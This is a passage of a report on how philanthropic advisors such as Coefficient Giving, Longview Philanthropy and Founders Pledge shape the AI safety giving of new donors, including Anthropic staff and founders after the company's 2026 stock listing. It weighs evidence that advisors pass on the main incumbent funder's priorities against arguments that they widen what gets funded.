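# Philanthropic advisors and the priorities of new AI safety donors

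## New AI safety donors and the advisors they turn to

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm by accident, through misuse or because a system acts against its developers' wishes. Much of the work happens inside AI companies, and much of the rest happens in university groups, research institutes and advocacy organizations that depend on donations. Donations fund technical research, especially on alignment (building systems that pursue the goals their developers intend) and control (limiting the damage a system can do if alignment fails). They also fund governance work, including advice to legislators and methods for checking how companies and states use their computing power, as well as the training and campaigning that bring people into the field.

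The usual case for funding AI safety work through philanthropy is about incentives. Coefficient Giving, a large funder and advisor, was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. In the essay announcing the change, it argued that AI companies collect the rewards of more capable systems quickly and for themselves, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

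Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is the main incumbent funder of AI safety, meaning that it has supplied much of the money for most of the field's short history. It acts on the advice of Coefficient Giving, whose staff find and recommend the grants. The two organizations began to fund AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT came out, and had put more than $580 million into it by November 2025, according to *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice*, an Associated Press report in The Independent. Other donors gave as well, but few could match the partnership's early start, large fortune and full-time staff.

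A new donor is a person or foundation that has recently begun to give substantial sums to AI safety, or is about to. New donors often turn to a philanthropic advisor, an organization that helps donors choose, vet and make gifts, usually with grantmaking staff of its own. The main ones for AI safety are Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge. The advice is controversial because some of the Coefficient Giving staff who advise new donors have also advised the incumbent donor for a decade. New donors may therefore fund what incumbents already favour because of the advice they received, without judging the matter independently. This report uses the term "inheritance of priorities" for this effect.

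Whether advisors make AI safety funding less diverse, and whether that does any harm, depends partly on what donors would have done without them. Persuading a donor to fund AI safety instead of buying a yacht adds money to the field, while steering a donor away from a research agenda nobody else had noticed may leave that agenda unfunded. It also depends on which kind of diversity the field lacks. Source diversity is the number of separate donors who supply the money, and judgement diversity is the number of people with independent views who decide where it goes. If ten donors pay into a fund with one manager, the field gains ten sources of money but only one person deciding how to spend it. The easiest thing to measure from outside is grantee overlap, the share of an advisor's grants, by number or by dollars, that goes to organizations an incumbent funder also supports.

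### Anthropic's listing and the shares behind it

The largest pool of new money comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds of the offering at about $93.5 billion, at $83 a share. Almost all of that cash went to the company, but the offering matters to charities because the shares that founders and staff already held now have a public price and will in time have buyers.

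In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, a *Fortune* article written four days after the debut, Canelakes (2026) distinguishes three channels through which Anthropic stock may reach charity. Of the channels that already hold their shares, the largest is the Public Benefit Fund, a company wholly owned by Anthropic. Anthropic has contributed 846.8 million shares to it, or 5% of the total, worth about $74 billion at the 23 November closing price of $87.64. The board may enlarge the stake if the share price rises far enough, and has announced no timetable for paying anything out.

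Employees are the second channel. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme in which they pledge shares to charity and the company matches them, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. A longer-serving employee who pledges stock worth $250,000 therefore generates $1 million for charity. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that staff have pledged about $23 billion, which would draw some $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95.

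The third channel is the personal wealth of Anthropic's seven co-founders: Dario Amodei (the chief executive), Jared Kaplan (the chief science officer), Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Sam McCandlish. Each has pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, calculated from the last private funding round that the pledged shares were worth $79.4 billion in October. At the offer price a month later, the same roughly 1.69 billion shares were worth $112 billion. Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force and no settled recipients.

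Holders cannot yet sell or transfer most of this stock because of lock-up agreements, which apply for a set time after a listing. For most holders, the lock-up lasts up to 180 days from the prospectus of 18 November 2026, until mid-May 2027, though Anthropic's results for the first quarter of 2027 could end it sooner. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, or until the results for the third quarter of 2027, but a portion of their shares can be sold or transferred around the 180-day mark.

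These limits are lifted in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the schedule from a prospectus that predates the final pricing, under which directors, staff and certain other holders, excluding the founders, could sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day and roughly 1.6 billion within 76 days. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that an individual employee can sell 10% on the first day, another 35% after the first quarterly results, and after that only through trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. So some employees already have cash. A November 2026 Associated Press report on the website of the broadcaster KSL gives a looser but fair summary, saying that many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

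Even then, donors may be slow to grant the money. Many employees will probably give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor pays into the account now, usually for an immediate tax deduction, and recommends grants from it later. US law does not require a minimum annual payout from these accounts. The very rich in general also tend to give slowly. Bradach's *Slow Philanthropy*, an essay from the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan, reports that US households with at least $500 million give about 1.2% of their assets a year, a rate that has not risen with their wealth. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, told the Associated Press that he expects people in AI to give faster. He may be right, but his company makes its money from such donors.

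Nobody knows how much of the total will reach AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund's first announced commitment, $200 million, is for research on AI's effects on workers. Dario Amodei set out the founders' pledge in an essay on the problem of concentrated wealth, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one co-founder will soon give to a government savings scheme for children. Employees seem the most likely source of money for AI safety. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* summarizes TechCrunch interviews, which suggest that employees' gifts will probably go to AI safety research and to organizations linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of giving that do the most good. This evidence is second-hand, and it concerns the intentions of people who have mostly not yet given.

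Charities are already courting these donors. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that he had met a couple of Anthropic employees, but that his relationships with the advisers who help donors plan their giving were perhaps more important. He said the soon-to-be-rich will have everyone with their phone number trying to knock down their doors, which gives them good reason to want an intermediary.

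### Who the three advisors are

Coefficient Giving grew out of Tuna and Moskovitz's search for advice on giving. In 2010, Tuna left her job as a journalist to work out how to give away most of the couple's Facebook fortune. The people she consulted tended to tell her to follow her passions. She thought this was a valid approach, but that philanthropy would miss some of its best chances to help people if every major donor took it. She and Moskovitz set up a research organization, whose staff took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014. The staff choose causes by importance (how many are affected, and how badly), neglectedness (how little money the problem already attracts) and tractability (how much more money would help). This approach has much in common with effective altruism, a movement Open Philanthropy has funded heavily. Tuna says, however, that most of the organization's outside funding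 partners are not part of that movement.

Coefficient Giving is a limited liability company with several affiliated nonprofits, and it charges donors nothing for advice. Bradach treats this as a new model, in which sponsoring philanthropists pay for an advisory service that other donors use free of charge. He says the sponsors' purpose is to direct more capital toward particular issues or approaches, and he names effective altruism as Coefficient Giving's approach. A sponsored advisor has less reason than a conventional firm to fear losing clients by pushing its own causes too hard, and Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has presented its advice as "a little bit more opinionated" than that of other consultants. He has also said there is no firm minimum gift, while the relaunch essay invites donors who want to give over $250,000 a year.

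Tuna and Moskovitz are also connected to the new wealth, as early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that they had moved their stake into a nonprofit, which the spokesperson did not name, to avoid profiting from it personally.

Longview Philanthropy is younger and has a narrower focus. Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018, and Simran Dhaliwal now runs it. Its grantmaking covers AI and nuclear weapons policy, and it also works on biological threats. When Longview announced a new service for mid-sized donors in 2025, its AI grantmaking team had two people. It now lists ten, with specialists in US policy, preventing the theft or sabotage of AI systems, verifying the use of computing power, and "digital minds" (whether AI systems could matter morally). Longview also employs an AI donor advisor who both counsels philanthropists and investigates grants.

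The service is free here too. Donors who believe in Longview's mission cover its running costs, and EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy*, an entry in the wiki of the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, names Open Philanthropy first among them, ahead of Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Justin Rockefeller and others. Longview sorts its own clients by size:

- People who give more than $1 million a year, and may give much more later, get the full service, from private teaching through to an assessment of what their grants achieved.
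- People who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, and who already accept the case for it, get the AI team's top recommendations and access to a private fund.
- Everyone else can give to a public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund.

For the middle group, Longview says it looks for projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full, or that need money from a particular kind of donor or a wider range of donors. If it follows that rule, its recommendations at this level should differ from the incumbent's own grants, at least in who pays for what.

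David Goldberg co-founded Founders Pledge, a charity, in 2015 for entrepreneurs who have no money to give yet because their wealth is in private company shares. It gives members free research, advice and help with grants across many causes, including AI safety. Members pledge a percentage of their proceeds, whereas the other two use dollar thresholds. Those who joined in 2020 pledged 12.3% on average.

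The commitment works in stages, and the founder signs first. Signing takes about five minutes, according to *YC and Founders Pledge* (Altman, 2016), in which Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, recommended the scheme. The pledge covers only the founder's personal proceeds, so it needs no consent from the board or investors. It can be a flat share or a rising one. Founders Pledge gives the example of 15% of the first $50 million and 80% of anything above that. A founder who made $60 million would then owe $15.5 million ($7.5 million on the first $50 million and $8 million on the rest), compared with $12 million under a flat 20% pledge.

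The founder owes nothing until they sell shares, usually when another company buys the business or when it lists on a stock exchange. The pledge then becomes legally binding, unlike the Anthropic founders' promise. The founder still has to decide where the money goes. Founders Pledge lets members give to any nonprofit in the world, either directly or through its own donor-advised fund, and offers advice and research to those who want them. Because members owe nothing until they sell, donations lag behind pledges. According to Founders Pledge's *Give more, better*, a guide to its US donor-advised fund, more than 2,000 members had pledged over $12 billion by March 2026 and donated more than $1.8 billion, roughly 15%.

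### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

For most of its life, Open Philanthropy worked for one client, Good Ventures. Its communications director used the phrase "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), which accompanied Berger's essay on 18 November 2025. Berger wrote that the organization had always meant to advise others once it had enough staff to support the foundation's own giving, and that it had stayed legally separate from Good Ventures for that reason.

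Berger's main argument for doing so now was that the more than $4 billion Good Ventures had given with the organization's help was a tiny fraction of what philanthropy could do. He said that only a quarter of the richest billionaires in the United States had given away as much as 5% of their fortunes, and that one of the most common reasons donors gave him and his colleagues for not giving more was a lack of confidence that they could find outstanding things to fund. He also argued that philanthropists allocate money badly. Most donors choose causes from personal passion or experience, reliable guidance is hard to find, there is no shared measure of success like profit in business, and a foundation that funds the wrong things does not go bankrupt. An advisor with a method for comparing causes could correct some of this.

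The case is coherent, but it depends on the method being good. Berger himself called the plurality of approaches in philanthropy "in many ways welcome". A donor who follows a passion may fund something the method overlooks, and each donor who adopts the method makes that less likely.

Open Philanthropy also had practical reasons to change its name. Many outsiders thought it was the same organization as Good Ventures, and others confused it with better-known organizations. The "Open" had partly referred to a habit of publishing notes on nearly every conversation with experts, which the staff gave up as the organization grew. In February 2025 the leadership debated whether to refresh the website or change the name, and they decided to change it once a naming agency had proposed a name they liked.

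The most important change for a new donor is that the organization's program areas, which had been internal divisions spending mainly Good Ventures' money, became pooled funds that anyone with enough money can join. A pooled fund combines money from several donors, and its managers choose the grants. Each fund has its own web page, which names the donors who agree to be listed and shows a set of featured grants. These pages replace the single grants database that the programs shared. A partnerships team, which had ten people at the time of the relaunch, offers donors the pooled funds, custom portfolios, learning sessions and practical help with matters such as legal vehicles and due diligence.

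The model for the funds came from global health. Open Philanthropy was looking for ways to expand its grants against lead poisoning when a donor it had worked with before, who had chosen lead independently, suggested a pooled fund. Twelve partners committed more than $125 million to the Lead Exposure Action Fund, in a field where philanthropy had previously spent $10 million to $15 million a year. The donor and the advisor seem to have shaped the plan together, which is some evidence that influence can run in both directions. But this is a single case, described by Coefficient Giving itself, and results are much easier to measure in lead poisoning than in AI safety.

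Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled, from over $100 million in 2024 to over $200 million in 2025. The 2025 figure was roughly a fifth of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed that year. The Associated Press found that the outside money from those two years went mostly to global health, so there is little evidence yet of how new donors will use the AI program, which the relaunch opened to them. Berger expects the AI boom to bring a surge of philanthropy and is preparing for larger growth in 2027, when Anthropic's lock-ups end, and in 2028. In July 2026 he said that there was a lot of room for other organizations and that he did not expect his own to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

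### What happens to $1 million

Suppose the long-serving Anthropic engineer described earlier has her $1 million and wants to spend it on AI safety. How much she decides for herself depends on which service she picks.

| Service | Who draws up the options | Who can refuse a grant | Who decides | What comes back to the donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund, Coefficient Giving | Fund staff | Fund staff | Fund staff; the donor chooses only the fund | A public page with featured grants |
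| Pooled fund, Longview (Frontier AI Fund) | Longview's AI team | Longview | Longview; the donor chooses only the fund | A private report on where the money went |
| Custom portfolio, Coefficient Giving | Staff, to fit the donor's priorities | Staff, by leaving a grant off the list; the donor, by declining it | The donor | Help with due diligence and grant administration |
| Grant recommendations, Longview | Longview's AI team | Longview, then the donor | The donor | A short analysis of each grant; with the full service, an impact assessment |
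| Learning sessions, either advisor | Staff plan the programme | No grant to refuse yet | The donor, later | Knowledge and contacts |
| Small-donor public fund, Longview (Emerging Challenges Fund) | Longview | Longview | Longview | Public information about the fund |
| Donor-advised fund, Founders Pledge (members only) | The donor, with advice if wanted | Founders Pledge, under its harm policy | The donor | The account's record of grants |

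A pooled fund requires the least work from a donor. If she gives $1 million to Coefficient Giving's AI fund, the staff decide how to spend it. The fund is the organization's old AI program, now open to other donors, so her money follows the same judgement that already guides Good Ventures in this area. The field gains another source of money, but nobody new decides where it goes. She may be content with that, since many people choose such funds to avoid the work. Anna McKelvey, a donor to the lead fund, told the Associated Press that giving through collaboratives meant she and her husband did not have to compete for talent or do the work twice.

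Longview's equivalent is the Frontier AI Fund, which opened in late 2024. The fund had raised $8.6 million when Longview announced its service for mid-sized donors, so a $1 million gift then would have made up more than a tenth of it. The donor would still have had no vote, because Longview's managers choose the grants. In its first nine months, to September 2025, the fund supported 18 organizations, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Longview does not publish its report on those grants but shares it with people looking to give more than $100,000, so she would know more than an outsider about whether the fund's grantees are also the incumbent's.

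A custom portfolio is a list of recommended grants that an advisor's staff draw up for one donor, who makes the final choice. Coefficient Giving builds portfolios around the donor's priorities, and offers them both to people who want to make their own decisions and in areas where it thinks a wider range of funders is especially important. The staff have already rejected many other grants before the donor sees the list, and she won't learn which ones unless she asks. Her independence therefore depends on how much she knows about the field from other sources and whether she proposes candidates of her own. At Longview, the process starts with an introductory call in which the chief executive or a program officer matches the donor to grants by interest, location and industry. The recommendations come from the AI team, which is also behind the Frontier AI Fund, so a donor who chooses a portfolio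 over the fund makes the final decision herself but still relies largely on the same people to find grants.

She could also start by learning. Coefficient Giving offers "learning journeys," customized sessions for donors who have the time to study a field in depth and enough money to transform it. A single gift of $1 million might not qualify. Longview's full service, which the EA Forum describes as free, includes an expert-led series, residential summits, and introductions to experts and other philanthropists. Longview reserves it for people who give more than $1 million every year, so she would have to persuade its staff that she plans to give more. If she spread her $1 million over four years, at $250,000 a year, she would be exactly at Coefficient Giving's guideline and well within Longview's middle tier.

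These sessions may have the most lasting effect of all the services, even though no money moves and nobody vetoes anything during them, because they come before the donor has views of her own. An advisor who introduces her to people who disagree with one another could turn her from a passive giver into a new independent judge. If she meets only grantees, she will probably come to sincerely share the incumbent's priorities, and outsiders would find it hard to tell her from a donor who had judged independently.

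Longview's public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, is for people with far less to give. Longview created it with Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income, and recommended its grants with input from that group's researchers. Donors decide only whether to contribute. Someone with $1 million who chose the fund would give up the private reports and recommendations for no obvious gain.

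The engineer could not use Founders Pledge in the ordinary way, because it serves entrepreneurs. A startup founder who had pledged 20% and made $5 million from a sale would have the same $1 million to give. Of all the services in the table, donors have the most freedom with Founders Pledge, since they can choose any nonprofit. The one exception is its donor-advised fund, where a "Zero Harm" policy lets staff refuse grants that might cause damage. This freedom makes the advice matter a great deal, because a founder who signed a pledge years ago and now has to choose among AI safety organizations he has never heard of has little to go on except his advisor's recommendations.

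## The argument that advisors pass on incumbent priorities

In October 2025, a month before it became Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy published a post calling for more funders of AI safety. It conceded that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged others to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a March 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, credits the organization for the admission but adds that new funders can correct the blind spots only if they don't outsource their decisions to Coefficient Giving.

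The argument is roughly that every funder misjudges some research, and when one supplies most of the money, its mistakes shape the whole field. Ten funders who each judged projects independently would make different mistakes, so a good project that one turned down could still be funded by one of the other nine. If all ten ask the same advisor, or advisors who think alike, the project gets the same answer from all of them.

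Transformer's writer calls this the risk of "group think" and is particularly concerned about the field's watchdogs. Many of the nonprofits that monitor companies like Anthropic employ people who share a worldview with Anthropic's staff, and billions of dollars from those staff would make that worldview even more prominent. Employees might also favour charities that suit their employer, but that is a separate worry because it would arise without any advisor. Leif Wenar, a philosophy professor at Stanford University, said he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees using their money to improve their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. On his view, a donor who defers to an advisor wastes the knowledge that would make her a useful new judge.

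The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder and that Longview has donated to its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Coefficient Giving's money did not prevent the criticism, which is mild evidence against the idea that funding leads to agreement, though it may have softened the tone.

People who hold this position also have to show that the advice changes what donors fund, because many of these donors may already agree with the incumbent. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Donors from this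 circle might choose the incumbent's grantees without ever speaking to an advisor, because they already share its priorities.

### Shared criteria

Longview Philanthropy's criteria are similar to Coefficient Giving's three tests for a cause (importance, neglectedness and tractability). Longview offers to introduce donors to experts on "the world's largest and most neglected issues". Its mission statement, listed in Impala's directory entry *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc*, is to move "as much impact-adjusted money as possible" toward reducing catastrophic and existential risks. Impact adjustment presumably means weighting each dollar by how much good the staff expect it to do. If they thought one grant would do half as much good per dollar as another, $1 million for the weaker one would count as $500,000. By its own measure, an advisor with this goal does better when a donor moves toward its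 ranking than when she backs an unusual choice of her own.

Shared criteria can explain why several advisors recommend AI safety. Transformer's writer thinks the field would probably not exist in its current form if effective altruists had not rated it highly on all three criteria.

The criteria explain less about which organizations within AI safety get the money, because neglectedness favours groups the incumbent doesn't fund. Suppose the incumbent gives one research group $10 million a year and has turned another down. Neglectedness alone favours the second group. But the advisor's staff also have to judge tractability, and for that they ask people who know the field. If they ask the experts who persuaded the incumbent to say no, the new donor will turn the group down too. Whether the criteria pass on the incumbent's choice of organizations therefore depends mostly on whom the staff consult.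 Longview draws on a network of more than 100 people in philanthropy, academia and industry, according to Giving What We Can. How many of them also advise Coefficient Giving is not public.

### Staff

Critics also suspect that advisors hire from organizations that incumbents fund, and that these employees bring the incumbents' opinions with them. There is little public evidence for this. Longview's website lists 35 staff with their titles and duties but gives no career histories.

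The clearest link is a single case in which an incumbent paid directly for the work of an advisor's grantmaker. In April 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*, Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years to support the grantmaking of Carl Robichaud, who now directs Longview's nuclear weapons program. But the grant covers nuclear weapons, not AI safety, and an incumbent could as easily fund a grantmaker to get a second opinion as to have its own repeated.

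Even a full set of career histories would do little to settle the question. Good Ventures has funded so much of the field that an advisor that hired experienced people at random would still hire many who had worked at a Good Ventures grantee. A better test would be how often the advisor's staff disagree with Coefficient Giving about particular grants, but neither organization reports this.

### Incumbent money for running costs

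The funding link between the incumbent and the advisors is the best documented of the channels. Open Philanthropy recommended about $20 million for Longview's running costs in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (2023)* records four grants totalling $4,020,258 under the date December 2023, and the amount was updated in August 2024. Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* records a grant of $15,961,273, which Open Philanthropy at first put at $15,162,840. By November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of grants to Longview had ten entries worth about $22.3 million, nine-tenths of it for running costs. The list had no operating grant later than October 2024, and none seems to have become public since.

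It is uncertain what share of Longview's budget this covers, because the records don't give the length of the October 2024 grant. GetHoldings' directory entry *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc* lists the annual revenue of Longview's US charity as $10.0 million but doesn't give the year. The grant exceeds that figure, so it probably covers more than one year. Over two years it would come to about $8 million a year, or 80% of the revenue, and over three years to about $5.3 million a year, or 53%.

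An estimate from staff numbers is similar. If each of Longview's 35 listed staff costs $200,000 a year with overheads, which is a guess, the total is $7 million a year, and the grant would cover a little over two years. Both estimates are rough. The revenue figure may leave out income at Longview's UK company, which Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure* describes as a subsidiary of the US charity, and it may include money that Longview passes on to grantees. Still, Good Ventures has probably paid for around half of Longview's running costs since late 2024, and perhaps much more.

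Founders Pledge has had similar support for longer, totaling about $15 million. Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge General Support* records the first grant, made in 2016, of $1,032,947 over two years, which helped the charity expand into Germany, France and Sweden and hire a developer. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $5,222,653 over three years in 2018, $1.5 million in December 2020 (*Founders Pledge — General Support (2020)*), $1 million in November 2021, and later $2.25 million over two years (*Founders Pledge — General Support (2023)*). Good Ventures' *Founders Pledge — General Support (2025)* records another $4 million for 2025 and 2026. Founders Pledge charges no membership fee, and when it announced the latest grant it called outside funding "vital" to its work (Founders Pledge 2025).

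The incumbent could influence an advisor's recommendations without telling it which charities to recommend, and none of these records contains such an instruction. When Open Philanthropy explained the 2018 renewal, it cited both the growth in pledges and the kind of organization members had gone on to donate to. If a funder looks at where clients' money went before renewing a grant, the advisor has a reason to care about that too. Open Philanthropy also paid $250,000 toward a matching campaign meant to draw members' donations to "highly effective charities", according to its *Founders Pledge Multiplier Initiative*. Whoever decides which charities qualify for a match has some influence over what members choose.

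Yet Founders Pledge's own figures suggest that members often gave to charities it had not recommended. Over its first decade, 2015 to 2024, each dollar it received for operations led to $35 in donations, of which only $7, or a fifth, went to charities it recommended. In 2024 alone, the share was about 62%, or $16 of every $26. Either the advice has become more persuasive, or the members who gave most in 2024 were the ones who already agreed with it. The figures cover every cause, and an AI safety donor may defer to advisors more than someone giving to a local school, because she has fewer opinions about the recipients.

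### What Longview's independence policy covers

Under its published independence policy, Longview Philanthropy takes no donations from companies or industry bodies with a direct commercial interest in its areas of work, including frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable models). It also takes none from the founders and board members of such companies, or from foundations they control. The policy also bars donors from directing or approving Longview's grant evaluations or its choice of focus areas.

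Longview's ban on industry money addresses a different risk from advisors passing on incumbent priorities. It would stop an Anthropic co-founder, though apparently not an ordinary employee, from paying Longview's salaries, and it doesn't mention grantmakers. Read literally, the policy would also exclude Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, because he co-founded Facebook, now Meta, which develops advanced AI models. But Longview may have adopted the policy after the 2024 grant, or it may have a narrower group of founders in mind.

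The rule against donor direction is more relevant, since it would stop Coefficient Giving from vetoing a grant or demanding one. But it can't do much about selection, because an incumbent that never interferes can still choose to fund the advisors it already agrees with, and those advisors can then hire more staff and reach more new donors than the ones it doesn't fund. Some donors also hold formal positions at Longview. Longview Philanthropy's *Organisational Structure* listed Justin Rockefeller, who helps pay for Longview's operations, as one of three board members of the US charity in April 2025. That is ordinary for a nonprofit, but it means donors are less separate from governance than the policy might suggest.

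Giving What We Can calls Longview's advice "independent" and argues that its separate vetting makes grantees less reliant on a few funders. The timing gives this some support. Longview began in 2018, and the earliest grant on Open Philanthropy's list appears to be the one for Robichaud's work in April 2022. Longview presumably had its own views before it received this money, which suggests that the two organizations agree because they started from similar ideas. If so, the money has amplified an existing agreement. But a new donor who wants a second opinion gains little more from an advisor that always agreed with Open Philanthropy than from one that came to agree after being funded.

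### Referrals and joint work between advisors

A donor who consults two advisors might think their opinions are independent when the advisors have already discussed the question with each other. The best evidence of cooperation between advisors is on nuclear risk. Founders Pledge, Longview and the funder PAX sapiens are founding members of a joint fund that made its first awards in January 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports nearly 500 applications to an open call and 12 grants worth $5.44 million.

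The two advisors do not appear to have copied each other's choices. Longview is listed as supporting ten of the 12 projects and Founders Pledge only one, a project on crisis communication that Longview did not back. Their shared applicant pool and review process could still narrow what both of them see, but the open call also brought them hundreds of proposals that neither would otherwise have received.

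Longview does introduce its clients to other groups. It has connected three donors with the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very wealthy people to give away most of their fortunes, and all three signed. Taryn Jensen, the Giving Pledge's relationship lead, sits on Longview's advisory board. Giving What We Can describes Longview's services to its own members, so an Anthropic employee who signed the Giving What We Can pledge years ago could find Longview that way. There seems to be no public record of Coefficient Giving, Longview and Founders Pledge referring AI safety donors to one another, though they may do so privately. A referral to someone the first advisor regularly disagrees with would widen a donor's choices.

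### Donor education

Kat Rosqueta, who runs the University of Pennsylvania's Center for High Impact Philanthropy, told Transformer that newly rich donors in technology often have an "ignorance gap" about the problems they want to solve, because their jobs have left them no time to study those problems. Advisors exist partly to close this gap. Transformer's writer notes that Wenar and others think the advisors overestimate how well informed they are, and that other people disagree.

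Open Philanthropy, the incumbent, has paid for some of this teaching. Its *Longview Philanthropy Effective Giving Information Sharing* records two grants, totaling $595,426, for free expert-led research and education on effective giving for the public and philanthropists. If every speaker assumes that safety research inside AI companies is worthwhile, a newcomer may never learn that some people in the field consider it harmful.

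Whether this happens depends on the guest lists and the content, and Longview's public descriptions don't include either. The most useful evidence would be what donors do afterwards. If donors who had attended Longview's briefings regularly funded work it had not recommended, or argued with its staff about a grant, the briefings would be teaching them to judge grants for themselves.

### Options chosen before the donor arrives

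Advisors save donors time by doing the search for them. Longview Philanthropy presents this as the attraction of its public Emerging Challenges Fund, whose donors don't have to look into an organization's budget, its record or the chance that someone else would fund it. An independent donor might answer those questions differently. The fund serves small donors, who could not do the work anyway, so little independent judgement is lost, but more is lost when a donor with $5 million accepts a ready-made list.

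How an organization gets onto the list also matters. According to Kindora's *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc*, an automatically compiled directory entry and so a weak source, Longview's Frontier AI Fund doesn't accept unsolicited applications. Longview's program on hardware for verifying how people use AI chips does accept them, with $2 million to $10 million available. People running a project that nobody in Longview's network has heard of can't apply to the Frontier AI Fund.

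Cameron Meyer Shorb has said that ties with advisors may matter more to his charity than ties with Anthropic's staff, which is what one would expect if advisors have become gatekeepers. He also told the Associated Press that he expects midsize donors to play an outsize role. These donors can't hire their own staff, so they benefit most from a shortlist. Organizations with the time and contacts to court advisors will do better than those without, whatever the quality of their work. But Shorb is only one person, and he works on wild animal welfare rather than AI safety. Charities also courted program officers at large foundations long before these advisors existed, and even donors without advisors hear mainly from the charities that manage to reach them.

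### Holly Elmore's accusation

A shortlist omits the organizations that advisors rejected, so most of them are hard to identify from outside. One exception is PauseAI US, which organizes volunteers to campaign for a pause in the development of advanced AI, and whose director, Holly Elmore, has complained in public. She wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an EA Forum post from around the end of 2025, that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for refusing to explore a pause as a policy or a cause for advocacy. She accused its staff of lying to her and said they had refused "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She added that many effective altruists took their cues from the refusal. If she is right, an incumbent's priorities can spread to other donors without formal advice.

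Her post alleges a motive but contains no documents from the 2023 exchange. The suspicion is understandable, since Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit only in 2025, two years after the refusal, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder is married to Anthropic's president. These facts establish that there was a conflict of interest to manage, but not why the staff said no.

Commenters offered more ordinary explanations. One pointed out that a refusal could mean the funder strongly opposed the application, that the applicant fell just under the bar, or anything in between. Another thought that people simply disagree about how well a pause movement would work, how much useful safety research can happen inside AI companies and how likely a catastrophe is. Elmore replied that the disagreement went deeper, and that effective altruists dismiss a pause because they fear losing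 their reputation with the industry and their access to it. None of the comments gives Coefficient Giving's account, and it doesn't appear to have answered the accusation elsewhere. It gave Transformer a statement for an article that repeated the charge, but the statement was about money it had raised from other donors.

But Elmore also said that PauseAI US has many funders, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two established supporters of AI safety work, and that its finances are probably healthier than those of charities that rely on Open Philanthropy. So at least two substantial funders were not deterred by the refusal. Her organization is still small, with three staff and a projected annual budget of $440,000. The case would support the inheritance argument only with evidence that an advisor had kept PauseAI US off a new donor's list, and none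 is public.

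## The argument that advisors widen what gets funded

Advisors reply to these criticisms that an advisor who works closely with an incumbent funder knows which good projects the incumbent has passed over, and can direct a new donor to them. Open Philanthropy made this case on 2 October 2025 in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, now published under the name Coefficient Giving. In the same post, it conceded that it provided a large share of the funding and gave four reasons why another donor's money would do unusual good.

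One reason is that Good Ventures doesn't fund some good projects. Open Philanthropy said its priorities were similar to the foundation's, but its staff sometimes found outstanding grants that the foundation chose not to make. It gave the example of conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy. A donor who takes this advice funds something Good Ventures doesn't. The advisor's staff still choose which projects to recommend, but in these cases they disagree with their own largest client.

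Who funds a policy group also affects who will listen to it, whereas a charity that hands out malaria nets can use anyone's money. Right-of-centre groups benefit from recognizably right-of-centre donors, and groups working on European policy from European ones. For this reason, Open Philanthropy said in October, it typically advised AI safety donors on their own giving rather than setting up centralized pooled funds. Less than seven weeks later, it relaunched as Coefficient Giving and opened its AI program as a pooled fund, though it still offered custom portfolios. By its October reasoning, a conservative donor who pays into the pooled fund does little for a conservative think tank, because the grant would presumably still come from Coefficient Giving.

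The third reason was that other funders could correct blind spots. Transformer's writer objected that they could not do so by leaving their decisions to the same advisor.

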